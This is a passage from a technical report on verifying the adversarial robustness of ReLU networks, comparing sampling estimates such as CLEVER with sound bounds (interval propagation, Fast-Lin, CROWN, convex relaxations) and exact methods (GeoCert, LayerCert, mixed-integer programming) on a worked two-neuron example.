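In the disc of radius 0.8 around (0, 0), the running example has two pieces, with slopes of length 1 and 5. With the larger slope length, the formula gives a radius of 2/5 = 0.4, which is sound.

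Computing L exactly is hard for a large network, and an obvious shortcut is to compute the slope at random points and keep the largest. In this disc, the steep piece is the thin sliver beyond the diagonal, which is h = 0.707 away from the centre. Its area is

R² arccos(h/R) − h√(R² − h²) ≈ 0.047,

which is about 2.3% of the disc. A hundred uniform samples all miss it with probability about 9%. In that case every sampled slope has length 1, and g(x)/L comes out as 2, the same wrong number that the affine model gave.

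The cap at R reduces the answer to 0.8. This happens to be safe, because the lowest value of the steep piece in the disc is 6 − 5 × 0.8 = 2. With R = 2 the cap would no longer help, but the steep piece would then fill 28% of the disc, and at least one of a hundred samples would be practically certain to land in it.

That protection disappears in higher dimensions. The part of a ball that lies beyond a hyperplane at distance h from the centre fits inside half of a smaller ball with radius √(R² − h²). In d dimensions, its share of the volume is therefore at most

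½(1 − h²/R²)^(d/2).

Adding inputs with zero weights to the running example changes neither the margin nor the distances, so the tie stays at distance 1.2. With R = 2, the base of the power is 0.875. For 100 inputs, the steep piece fills at most 0.063% of the ball, and a hundred samples all miss it with probability above 93%. If they do, the formula returns 2, which is larger than the exact radius. For 300 inputs, even 204,800 samples would all miss the steep piece with probability above 99.9%. The ECG lead has 5,000 inputs.

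Random points around an input usually get little closer to a particular hyperplane, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. An attacker can choose a direction that leads straight to the hyperplane. Any simple function, such as a polynomial, that is fitted to the network's outputs at random points has the same weakness.

In a trained network with thousands of region boundaries, random points cross many of them, so the sampled slopes vary but can still miss the extremes. Lee and colleagues studied an 18-layer residual network for photographs, allowing every pixel value to change by up to 8/256. For each of 1,024 test photographs, they measured how much the slopes of the correct class's score changed, in ℓ1 distance. Over 8,000 random points, the average change was 777 for the median photograph. A genetic algorithm searching for the largest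 change reached 1,118, though the most extreme random points may have come closer to this than their average did. At the points found by the search, the predicted class differed for only 42 of the photographs, so even a large change in slope usually did not change the prediction.

### CLEVER, the criticism and the reply

CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) is the best-known score of this kind. It uses the formula above but estimates L from samples in a more careful way:

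1. Draw a batch of random points in the ball and compute the length of the margin's slope at each.
2. Keep the largest value in the batch, and repeat for many batches.
3. Fit a reversed Weibull distribution to these maxima. This distribution, from the statistics of extremes, has a finite upper end.
4. Use the fitted upper end as L.

The fit can give a value above every sampled slope, which partly corrects for points the sampling missed. But it cannot correct for a linear piece that contains no sampled points. If all the sampled maxima equal 1, the fit cannot detect an unsampled piece with a slope of 5.

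*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) argues that an estimate of a bound is not necessarily a bound, and gives a counterexample. It takes a network that is highly sensitive to its input and rounds every input value up to the next multiple of 1/255 before the network receives it. The predictions barely change, but the output becomes piecewise constant, with zero slope almost everywhere. The random points that CLEVER samples almost never land on a jump, so CLEVER treats the network as constant and scores it as highly robust.

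The theory behind CLEVER requires a function without jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump in the staircase with a steep ramp. Narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling a non-zero slope arbitrarily low. Two ReLUs are enough to build a ramp, so the counterexample is a piecewise-linear network of the kind this report covers. When there are many inputs, the ramps must be extremely narrow, because every input value in a sample has its own chance of landing on one.

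Goodfellow also argued that finite precision makes every non-constant function on a computer a step function, and that CLEVER gives no warning when such effects make its estimate wrong. The precision argument is weak for ReLU networks, because back-propagation computes the slopes of the affine pieces from the weights and never compares outputs at nearby points. The lack of a warning is more serious, because a high score looks the same whether the network is robust or the samples missed something.

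Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is a tool for network designers, who know every layer and can allow for one that hides the slopes. For such layers they borrow Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which applies the rounding when computing outputs but treats it as the identity when computing slopes.

The test used a 121-layer network and 100 ImageNet photographs, excluding misclassified ones, with 200 batches of 1,024 samples. With the second most likely class as the target, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 after reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 after JPEG compression. The score fell in both cases, whereas it would have risen if the rounding had falsely inflated it.

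The reply deals with the staircase if the user knows it is there. Goodfellow had already granted that such a user might get reasonable estimates by removing the layer. But the technique does not turn the estimate into a bound. The running example has no rounding layer, and its slopes are exact at every sampled point, yet a hundred samples can still miss the steep piece. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average perturbation of 0.206 on the same photographs, which is above the average score of 0.142, but the score could still have been too high for individual photographs.

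### Checks on a claimed radius

A reviewer who has the network and a list of claimed radii can test them with a few calculations:

1. Compute d_B and d_D separately, and flag any input where a pre-activation is zero or within rounding error of zero. If d_D ≤ d_B, then d_D is exact. If d_D is larger and the claimed radius equals d_D, the claim has no proof behind it.
2. Evaluate the network at the point where the affine model predicts a tie. A margin clearly different from zero shows that the model has failed before reaching that point. A margin of zero confirms only that the exact radius is no larger, since another tie may be nearer.
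3. Attack the network inside the claimed radius. One success refutes the claim, while a failed attack proves nothing. Singla and Feizi used two attacks in this way as a partial check on their certificates, and every certified radius was smaller than the perturbations that the attacks found.
4. Label every number as exact, a lower bound or an estimate, according to how the calculation produced it. Surviving an attack does not turn an estimate into a lower bound.

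The attack in the third check needs a good starting point. Suppose the claimed radius at (0, 0) is 2 and the attack starts there and follows the slope downhill. The slope is (1, 0), so the attack moves left, crosses x1 = −1 and stops on the flat piece, where the margin is a constant 1. It never reaches (1, 1), which is within the claimed radius at a distance of 1.41 and has a margin of −1.

Random starting points solve the problem in two dimensions, because 28% of them land on the steep piece. Following the slope from there leads to (1.2, 1.6), where the margin is −4. In thousands of dimensions, random starts fail for the same reason as random samples. Starting just beyond each of the nearest region boundaries is more reliable, and computing d_B already gives their positions. In the running example, the nearest point on the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5), and the slope just beyond it is (−3, −4).

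Applied to the running example, the checks give these labels:

| Input | Calculation | Radius | What the checks find | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | d_D | 0.2 | d_D ≤ d_B, and the margin is 0 at the predicted tie | Exact |
| (0, 0) | Smaller of d_B and d_D | 0.707 | d_B < d_D | Lower bound |
| (0, 0) | d_D alone | 2 | Margin 1 at the predicted tie and −1 at (1, 1) | Estimate, refuted |
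| (1, 0) | d_D on the "off" piece | 3 | A ReLU at zero, and a margin of 0 at distance 0.6 | Estimate, refuted |
| (1, 0) | Both touching pieces | 0.6 | Margin 0 at (1.36, 0.48) | Exact |
| (0, 0) | 100 sampled slopes with R = 0.8, all missing the steep piece | 0.8 | No change of prediction inside | Estimate |

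## Bounding the network over a whole ball

One sound way to certify a radius is to compute a lower bound on g that holds throughout the ball, and to accept the radius if that bound is positive. Sampling slopes does not give a certificate, because the sample can miss a steep piece. The lower bound holds across region boundaries, and computing it does not require listing the regions. It is usually below the true minimum of g, so these methods are sound but incomplete, meaning they can reject a radius that is safe.

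In the running example, we can compute the minimum margin exactly over the square where x1 and x2 both lie between −ε and ε, for ε between 0.5 and 1. The first ReLU stays on throughout (at ε = 1 it just reaches zero on the left edge), and the second is unstable. Below the diagonal, the margin is 2 + x1, which is at least 1. Beyond the diagonal, it is 6 − 3x1 − 4x2, whose minimum is 6 − 7ε, at the corner (ε, ε). The exact ℓ∞ radius at (0, 0) is therefore 6/7 ≈ 0.857, compared with the 0.5 certified by the linear region around the input.

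### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method carries a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network. Tang describes two steps for each layer:

1. For the lower limit of a pre-activation, multiply each positive weight by the lower limit of its input and each negative weight by the upper limit, then add the products and the bias. For the upper limit, swap the two.
2. Apply the ReLU to both limits. Because a ReLU never decreases as its input grows, its output stays between the results.

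With ε = 0.6, the pre-activations lie in [0.4, 1.6] and [−2.2, 0.2], so h1 is at least 0.4 and h2 is at most 0.2. The margin 1 + h1 − 4·h2 is then at least 1 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0.6, which certifies the radius 0.6. For general ε the calculation gives

g ≥ 1 + (1 − ε) − 4(2ε − 1) = 6 − 9ε,

so intervals certify every radius below 2/3.

At ε = 0.6 the true minimum is 1.4, well above the bound of 0.6. The lower limit of h1 requires x1 = −ε, while the upper limit of h2 requires x1 = +ε, and no single input satisfies both. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic computes each neuron's range separately, even though the neurons share inputs.

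This loss occurs even when no ReLU is unstable. Around (1, 1), where the network predicts B, both ReLUs stay active for ε up to 0.5, so the margin is affine. The exact radius is 1/7 ≈ 0.143, but interval bounds only guarantee a margin of at least 1 − 9ε, which certifies a radius of 1/9 ≈ 0.111.

### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

To keep track of shared inputs, a method can bound each neuron by linear functions instead of constants. A stable ReLU is already linear on the ball. For an unstable one with pre-activation z between l < 0 and u > 0, the output h satisfies three inequalities:

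- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The third is the straight line between the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. The three enclose a triangle in the (z, h) plane, the smallest convex set containing the ReLU's graph over that range. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) attributes this relaxation to a 2017 paper by Rüdiger Ehlers.

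If the input and output of each unstable ReLU can be any point in its triangle, minimising g over an ℓ∞ ball becomes a linear program. Every input in the ball corresponds to a feasible point of the program, so the program's minimum cannot exceed the true minimum of g. It can be lower, because the program also has feasible points that no input produces.

In the running example, the second pre-activation runs from −1 − 2ε to 2ε − 1. The upper line has slope (2ε − 1)/(4ε), and

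h2 ≤ (2ε − 1)/(4ε) · (x1 + x2 + 2ε).

Because h2 has weight −4 in the margin, only this upper line is needed to bound the margin from below. Substituting the line for h2 gives a linear function of x1 and x2 whose minimum over the square is 4 − 5ε. The triangle therefore certifies every radius below 0.8.

The remaining loss comes from the middle of the range. At ε = 0.8, the relaxed margin reaches its minimum of zero at (−0.8, 0.8). The second pre-activation there is −1, so the real h2 is 0 and the real margin is 1.2, but the line allows h2 to be 0.3. The relaxation is exact at the corner (0.8, 0.8), where the real margin is lowest, because the line touches the ReLU there.

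### Carrying linear bounds back to the input

Linear programs are slow for large networks, partly because the triangles need a range [l, u] for every hidden neuron, and finding each end takes another linear program. Fast-Lin, the method of Weng and colleagues, avoids the solver by keeping only one line below and one line above each unstable ReLU. The calculation at ε = 0.8 goes as follows:

1. Compute the range of each pre-activation in the first layer. These are affine functions of the input, so the ranges are exact: [0.2, 1.8] and [−2.6, 0.6].
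2. Write down the lines. The first ReLU is stable, so h1 = x1 + 1. The second satisfies h2 ≤ 0.1875(x1 + x2 + 1.6).
3. Start from the margin 1 + h1 − 4·h2 and substitute. A neuron with a positive weight gets its lower line and a neuron with a negative weight gets its upper line. The result is g ≥ 0.8 + 0.25x1 − 0.75x2.
4. Minimise over the ball with the dual norm. In ℓ∞ the minimum is 0.8 − 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.75) = 0, so 0.8 is the limit of what this bound certifies.

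In a deeper network, step 3 repeats from the last hidden layer back to the first, leaving only input variables. The ranges for each later hidden layer come from the same backward substitution, started at that layer's neurons. Step 4 works for any ℓp norm. Fast-Lin certifies an ℓ2 radius of 1.10 for the running example, where the exact radius is at most 1.2.

The substitution should start from the margin, because bounding the two class scores separately gives 1 + h1 ≥ 2 − ε and 4·h2 ≤ 4(2ε − 1), and the difference is 6 − 9ε, the same as the interval result. Weng and colleagues recommend merging the subtraction into the last layer's weights, as do Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. This takes one backward substitution for each rival class.

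The upper line of an unstable ReLU is fixed, but h ≥ a·z is a valid lower bound for any a between 0 and 1. Fast-Lin gives the lower line the same slope as the upper line, so both bounds use the same coefficients. CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, chooses a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the ReLU and the lower line, which is (a·l² + (1 − a)·u²)/2. For the second ReLU at ε = 0.8, the area is 0.18 with CROWN's slope and 0.78 with Fast-Lin's. DeepPoly, which comes from work on abstract interpretation in program analysis, also lets the two slopes differ, and Salman and colleagues include it alongside CROWN in their framework.

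The lower slope doesn't affect the running example's margin, but it would matter with a second hidden layer. In the earlier example of a third ReLU with pre-activation h1 + 2·h2 − 1.5, the true minimum of the pre-activation at ε = 0.8 is −1.3. CROWN gives this value because its lower line for h2 is zero. Fast-Lin's lower line for h2 is negative over much of the square, so its bound falls to −2.275. Interval bounds also give −1.3, so a linear bound can be looser than an interval bound. Tang's algorithm therefore computes both for each layer and keeps the tighter one.

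Zhang and colleagues measured radii 19% to 26% larger with CROWN than with Fast-Lin on two large networks. They averaged over 100 test images and certified each against only one randomly chosen rival class, so the radii against all classes would be smaller.

| Network | Fast-Lin, ℓ∞ radius | CROWN, ℓ∞ radius | Fast-Lin, seconds | CROWN, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
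| Small colour photographs, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 9.0 | 16.7 |

The times are for one processor core. On the photographs, even the larger radius is less than half a grey level. Weng and colleagues found that Fast-Lin's radii were within 35% of those from methods based on linear programming, and usually within about 10%. Fast-Lin ran 33 to 14,000 times faster than those methods.

Minimising the area is only a rule of thumb. For example, ReLU(t) − t is never negative for t between −2 and 1, but CROWN's rule sets a = 0 and gives the lower bound −t, whose minimum is −1. Setting a = 1 gives the exact bound, 0. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes the later version of the method, which leaves a as a free parameter for each unstable neuron. A program can then adjust the slopes by gradient steps to raise the final bound. Every value between 0 and 1 is valid,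 so the bound is sound whenever the program stops.

### From a yes or no to a radius

All these methods answer a question about one fixed ε. There is generally no formula for the largest ε that passes, because the ranges [l, u], and with them the lines, change with ε. Weng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues find it by bisection. With the linear bound on the running example, and a search between 0.5 and 1, the first tests are:

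| ε tested | Lower bound on g | Result | Radius lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | certified | 0.75 and 1 |
| 0.875 | −0.375 | undecided | 0.75 and 0.875 |
| 0.8125 | −0.0625 | undecided | 0.75 and 0.8125 |
| 0.78125 | 0.094 | certified | 0.78125 and 0.8125 |

The last column refers to the largest radius this bound can certify. The certificate is the largest ε that passed, 0.78125. Each successful test is a complete proof, so the result is sound however the search chose its values. A failed test does not limit the exact radius, and here the network is robust at 0.8125 even though the test fails there.

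A failed test in plain bisection yields no certificate at all, although the calculation has produced a linear function that stays below g throughout the ball. Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019), in *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, use that function to certify a smaller ball. Let U·x + p be the linear lower bound on the margin against one rival class, computed for radius ε. Its distance to zero from the input is

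d = (U·x + p)/‖U‖_q,

or zero if the numerator is negative. With several rival classes, d is the smallest of these distances. The hyperplanes where the linear bounds reach zero form the polyhedral envelope, and min(ε, d) is a certified radius. Within distance ε the linear functions are valid lower bounds, and within distance d they are positive.

This has the same form as min(d_B, d_D), the certificate from the linear region, but here the user chooses the radius ε within which the linear function must be valid. A larger ε makes the function looser.

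In the running example, d equals 4 − 4ε for ε between 0.5 and 1. At ε = 0.85, the ordinary test fails because the bound on g is −0.25. The method still certifies a radius of 0.6, because d is 0.6. At ε = 1, d is 0 and the method certifies nothing. The partial radius min(ε, 4 − 4ε) is largest at ε = 0.8, where it equals 0.8, the radius that bisection approaches.

Partial radii speed up the search because a failed test can raise the lower end of the interval as well as lower the upper end. For digit networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, Liu and colleagues needed 7.7 to 10.8 tests on average, depending on the training method, compared with 12 for plain bisection. The saving was smaller for convolutional digit networks, which needed 10.6 to 11.7 tests. Their published search returns the midpoint of the final interval, which may be slightly larger than any radius it has proved, so a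 user who wants a sound radius needs the lower end instead.

### What single-neuron relaxations cannot reach

Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and the triangle's linear program all relax one activation at a time. Salman and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can give a better bound than the tightest convex relaxation of each activation, which for a ReLU is the triangle. Solving the dual problem, which maximises a lower bound instead of minimising the margin, does not help either. Wong and Kolter's method uses the dual, and Weng and colleagues note that with one choice of its variables it computes the same layer bounds as Fast-Lin.

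The theorem does not determine how far the ceiling lies below the exact answer. To measure this, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs for every hidden neuron, which took more than 22 processor-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows results for digit-classification networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each figure is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or the method fails to certify against ℓ∞ perturbations, so lower is better. The exact solver had an hour for each problem, and where it ran out of time, the table gives the range of possible values.

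| Training | ε | Exact solver | Tightest triangle relaxation | Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.2–5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the first three networks, even the best possible triangle relaxation leaves many robust images uncertified. The last network is different because it was trained using a bound of this type. Salman and colleagues also compared radii, though on only ten images from each dataset. For digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, the perturbations an attack found were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radii. Part of that gap may exist because the attack missed smaller perturbations that would also have worked.

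They attribute the looseness to treating the neurons in a layer separately, to errors that accumulate as loose ranges in early layers widen the later ones, and to the precision lost at each unstable ReLU. The running example has exact ranges and only one unstable ReLU, but that ReLU alone reduces the radius from 0.857 to 0.8.

The ceiling applies to relaxations that see only a neuron's pre-activation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it by relaxing the ReLU together with the weighted sum in front of it and the limits on each input to that sum. In the running example at ε = 0.8, this adds the inequality

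h2 ≤ 0.375(x1 + 0.8).

The inequality holds because h2 must be zero when x1 = −0.8, can be at most 0.6 when x1 = 0.8, and cannot rise above the straight line between those two points. The triangle does not include this inequality because it involves x1 separately, not only through the sum x1 + x2. Adding it gives g ≥ 0.8 − 0.5x1 ≥ 0.4, and 0.4 is the true minimum. For ε from 2/3 to 1, the same construction gives 6 − 7ε, which reaches zero at the exact radius, 6/7. The result is exact because only one ReLU is unstable.

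With several unstable ReLUs, the relaxation can still allow combinations of outputs that the network cannot produce. Suppose that two ReLUs both receive t, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The difference is always zero. At t = 0, however, each triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5, so the relaxed difference can reach 0.5. Including the weighted sum does not help, because each ReLU has only one input. A multi-neuron constraint, which bounds the two outputs jointly, removes the error here by requiring them to be equal. Real networks seldom contain exact duplicates, but neurons with similar weights cause a smaller error of the same kind.

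Tang cites two methods that relax neurons jointly to narrow the gap that Salman and colleagues measured. The computation required limits the size and number of groups that can be relaxed this way. A group of k unstable ReLUs can have up to 2^k on/off patterns, and an exact joint relaxation has to enclose all of them. A layer with 1,000 unstable ReLUs contains 499,500 pairs, so a program has to select which groups to constrain.

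### Choosing a bound

The methods rank as follows on the running example, with all radii in ℓ∞. The last column gives the computation each method needs for m layers of n neurons, leaving out constant factors. The entries in that column for intervals and linear bounds come from Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Radius at (0, 0) | Radius at (1, 1) | Cost of one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.667 | 0.111 | m·n² |
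| Intervals for hidden layers, linear bounds for the margin | 0.8 | 0.143 | m·n³ |
| Linear bounds throughout (Fast-Lin, CROWN) | 0.8 | 0.143 | m²·n³ |
| Triangle with a linear program | 0.8 | 0.143 | up to two linear programs per hidden neuron |
| Triangle extended to the weighted sum | 0.857 | 0.143 | linear program with more inequalities |
| Exact radius | 0.857 | 0.143 | exponential in the worst case |

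The second row shows the mixed method, CROWN-IBP. It matches CROWN here because the network has only one hidden layer, and interval arithmetic already gives that layer's exact ranges. In deeper networks, CROWN-IBP's hidden ranges are usually wider than CROWN's.

Whether intervals or linear bounds certify more images can depend on how the network was trained. Liu and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons on handwritten digits, at ε = 0.1. For a network trained with interval bounds, intervals left 15.2% of the test images misclassified or uncertified, while the linear method Fast-Lin left 87.3%. For a network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, intervals left 69.2% and Fast-Lin 12.9%. Running intervals first is therefore worthwhile on any network, since they take little more computation than a forward pass. Both methods are sound, so the larger of the two radii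 is valid.

If interval bounds fail, backward linear bounds are the natural next step. Liu and colleagues used them to test a small convolutional network with about 9,300 ReLUs on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The test took about 218 seconds on a single graphics card, or roughly 0.02 seconds per image. Linear bounds remain the basis of the strongest tools. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, combines CROWN's backward substitution with tuned lower slopes, and splits unstable ReLUs into their on and off cases when the bound is still too loose.

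Linear programs and multi-neuron constraints are better reserved for inputs whose bound is only slightly negative. When the bound is far below zero, the network itself is often the cause. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a digit-classification network trained on adversarial examples resisted a strong attack on 91% of the images, but Fast-Lin certified only about 2%. Each additional layer loosens the bounds further. Liu and colleagues also note that methods of this type are better suited to the ℓ∞ norm, because they bound hidden neurons one at a time and so enclose each layer in a box even when the input set is a sphere.

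## Finding the exact radius

At (0, 0) in ℓ∞, the linear bounds certify a radius of 0.8, while the exact radius is 6/7 ≈ 0.857. Complete methods close such gaps by examining the on/off patterns that the bounds don't rule out. GeoCert explores the linear regions outward from the input. Mixed-integer programming gives every unstable ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1. Branch and bound splits unstable ReLUs one at a time and bounds each case separately. The min–max form rewrites the whole network as one formula. All of these methods can take exponential time, as expected from the NP-completeness theorem, so their usefulness depends on how many cases they have to examine.

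### Growing a ball region by region

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, extend the single-region calculation to as many regions as needed to find the radius. Their algorithm, GeoCert, stores the facets (flat sides) of linear regions in a priority queue and always removes the one closest to the input first.

1. Compute the linear region around the input and put its facets in the queue, each with its distance from the input. If the decision boundary cuts through the region, put that cut in the queue too.
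2. Remove the nearest entry.
3. If it belongs to the decision boundary, stop. Its distance is the exact radius.
4. Otherwise, cross the facet. If the region on the other side is new, add its facets and any piece of the decision boundary inside it. Return to step 2.

The distance to a facet can be greater than the distance to its hyperplane, because the nearest point on the hyperplane may lie outside the facet. Computing the distance to each facet therefore requires solving a separate convex optimisation problem, which is a linear program for ℓ∞ and a quadratic program for ℓ2.

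In the running example, the queue for ℓ2 starts with the diagonal at 0.707 and the vertical line at 1. The affine model's tie at x1 = −2 does not enter the queue, because it lies outside the region.

| Entry removed | Distance | Region entered | Entries added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal x1 + x2 = 1 | 0.707 | h1 on, h2 on | Decision boundary at 1.2, upper part of the vertical line at 2.24 |
| Vertical line x1 = −1 | 1.0 | Both off | Left part of the diagonal at 2.24 |
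| Decision boundary 3x1 + 4x2 = 6 | 1.2 | None | Stop |

The exact ℓ2 radius at (0, 0) is therefore 1.2. The ℓ∞ search is shorter because it removes the diagonal at 0.5 and then the decision boundary at 6/7, before reaching the vertical line at 1.

Every distance removed from the queue is a certified radius, even if the search hasn't finished. A user who stops the ℓ2 search after the second step has certified a radius of 1.0, although Fast-Lin's bound gives 1.10 without any search.

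The algorithm is correct because the regions form a polyhedral complex, as Jordan and colleagues prove. This means that any two regions that touch share a complete face of both. Square tiles in a grid have this property, but bricks in a staggered wall do not, because the long side of one brick borders parts of two others. Region boundaries bend only where they meet another boundary, and the pieces on either side of the bend meet it at the same place. For example, the third ReLU introduced earlier switches along a line that bends at (0.5, 0.5), which is on the diagonal.

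A facet therefore separates at most two regions, so crossing it leads to only one neighbour. For almost all choices of weights, the neighbour's pattern differs in a single ReLU. A straight line from the input to the nearest tie passes from region to region through facets, none of which is farther from the input than the tie. GeoCert removes all of these facets before it removes any more distant part of the decision boundary, so it always finds the nearest tie first.

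A search of this kind could be intractable when polytopes overlap arbitrarily, even if there are few of them. Jordan and colleagues construct k polytopes in n dimensions, each with two sides, whose union has a boundary of roughly k^(n−1) flat pieces. If the polytopes instead form a polyhedral complex, the boundary has at most as many pieces as the polytopes have sides in total.

Two additions make GeoCert faster. An attack gives an upper limit on the radius, so the program can discard every facet beyond it, usually after a quick check on the facet's hyperplane. The program can also order the facets by distance plus g/L, where L is an upper limit on the slope of the margin g. The margin can fall by at most L per unit of distance, so this sum never exceeds the exact radius for facets on the way to the nearest tie. In the running example, the attack at (1, 1) confines the search to a disc of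 radius 1.41, in which the slope is at most 5. The smallest value of the sum is then 1.2 on both the diagonal and the vertical line, so the lower bound reaches the exact radius before GeoCert crosses any facet. On a real network, L is usually a loose limit and the gain is smaller.

### Using the layers to search less

Deeper layers only subdivide the regions of earlier ones, but GeoCert treats all regions alike. Adding the third ReLU to the running example splits the diagonal side of the wedge around the origin into two facets at x1 = 0.5, and GeoCert computes a distance to each. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) introduces LayerCert, which starts from the wedges of the first layer. LayerCert computes one distance to the whole side and subdivides a wedge only when the search reaches it.

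This basic version visits the same full regions as GeoCert, in the same order, but solves fewer and smaller optimisation problems. Lim and colleagues prove that, if both algorithms order facets by plain distance, each problem LayerCert solves can be paired with a separate GeoCert problem that has all the same constraints and possibly more.

LayerCert adds bounds so that it visits fewer regions. If interval arithmetic shows that the margin stays positive throughout a first-layer region, it skips that region and all the regions inside it. A linear lower bound from CROWN can also rule out part of the ball at the start. For the ℓ∞ square of radius 1 in the running example, the bound is g ≥ −x2, so every tie in the square has x2 ≥ 0 and the search can ignore the lower half.

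Experiments with both algorithms used very small networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. On a network with two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs, Jordan and colleagues found that the exact ℓ∞ radius averaged 0.187 over 128 images, while Fast-Lip, a quick bound based on slopes, averaged 0.132. GeoCert took 4.0 seconds per image, and a mixed-integer solver took 0.7 seconds. For the ℓ2 radius, GeoCert took 22 seconds and the solver took 5.8.

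They also stopped both methods after five minutes on a network with three such layers, before either had finished. For the five images they list, GeoCert had proved ℓ2 radii between 1.36 and 2.50, and the mixed-integer solver had proved either 1.0 or 2.0. The comparison is biased towards GeoCert, because the solver tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and could not report values between them.

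Lim and colleagues tested 12 networks with two to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 ReLUs, on 100 images each. They searched up to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, with a limit of 30 minutes per image on one processor core. A LayerCert variant with added bounds was the fastest method on every network. But with only 150 ReLUs, in three hidden layers of 50, every method ran out of time before finding the exact radius for at least one image.

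### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables can take only whole values. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe an unstable ReLU exactly in this form. Let z be its pre-activation, with limits l < 0 and u > 0, and let h be its output. The constraints are:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
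- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1

If a = 0, the second line forces h to be zero, so h ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the third line becomes h ≤ z, so h equals z. The remaining constraints hold automatically in each case. A stable ReLU needs no variable a. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle from the previous section.

The program can minimise the size of the perturbation directly, so it needs no bisection. In the running example, the attack at (1, 1) limits the ℓ∞ search to the square of radius 1, where only h2 is unstable, with l = −3 and u = 1. The solver first lets a vary between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem has a tie at the origin itself, with h2 = 0.5, so the first lower bound on the radius is zero. The solver then fixes a:

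- With a = 0, the margin is 2 + x1, which cannot reach zero in the square.
- With a = 1, a tie requires 3x1 + 4x2 = 6, and the nearest such point is (6/7, 6/7).

The exact radius is 6/7. In ℓ2 the objective becomes quadratic, and the answer is 1.2.

The tighter the limits l and u, the closer the relaxed problem is to the exact one. Several earlier formulations replaced these limits with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and u. In the running example, M is 3, so the relaxed h2 at the origin can reach 1 instead of 0.5, and the relaxed margin falls from 0 to −2. With weaker bounds like these, the solver must examine more cases.

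Tjeng and colleagues first compute the limits by interval arithmetic. They then use slower linear programs only for neurons not yet proved to be on or off, since tighter limits make no difference for the rest. They tested the effect of removing each part of their method on a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

| Version | Mean time per image | Images that timed out |
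|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.5 s | None |
| Linear programs for every neuron | 7.8 s | None |
| Limits computed for all valid images instead of the ball | 58 s | 0.47% |
| −M and M instead of l and u | 4,598 s | 3.0% |

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, was the leading complete verifier at the time. Tjeng and colleagues report that their method found exact ℓ∞ radii for digit classifiers roughly 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They took Reluplex's times from Weng and colleagues, so different hardware may explain some of the gap, but hardly a factor of 100.

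The number of unstable ReLUs predicts running time much better than network size does. The next table shows digit classifiers at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, with a time limit of 1,200 seconds per image.

| Training | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Mean time | Images undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter's bound, large convolutional | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 0.01% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound, small convolutional | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | None |
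| Adversarial examples, small convolutional | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 3.00% |
| Adversarial examples, fully connected | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s | None |
| Semidefinite bound, fully connected | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 16.45% |

The 500-ReLU network in the last row was harder to verify than the one with 48,064 ReLUs. When time is limited, a complete method can fail on inputs that an incomplete one certifies. On the 500-ReLU network, the solver ran out of time on 372 images that the semidefinite training method's own verifier certified.

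Exact answers also show how many errors attacks miss. For a network that Tjeng and colleagues tested at a radius of 0.4, a strong gradient attack caused errors on 39.2% of the test images, but errors were possible on 49.0%.

Their largest network was a residual classifier for small colour photographs, with 107,496 ReLUs. Verification left only 0.31% of the images undecided at a radius of 8/255. But the network misclassified 73% of the images even without a perturbation, so the result is little evidence about large networks that are also accurate.

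### Branch and bound

A mixed-integer solver works by branch and bound. It fixes some of the 0/1 variables, solves a linear program, and discards the case if the result rules out a violation. Specialised verifiers do the same but replace the linear programs with the faster linear bounds from the previous section.

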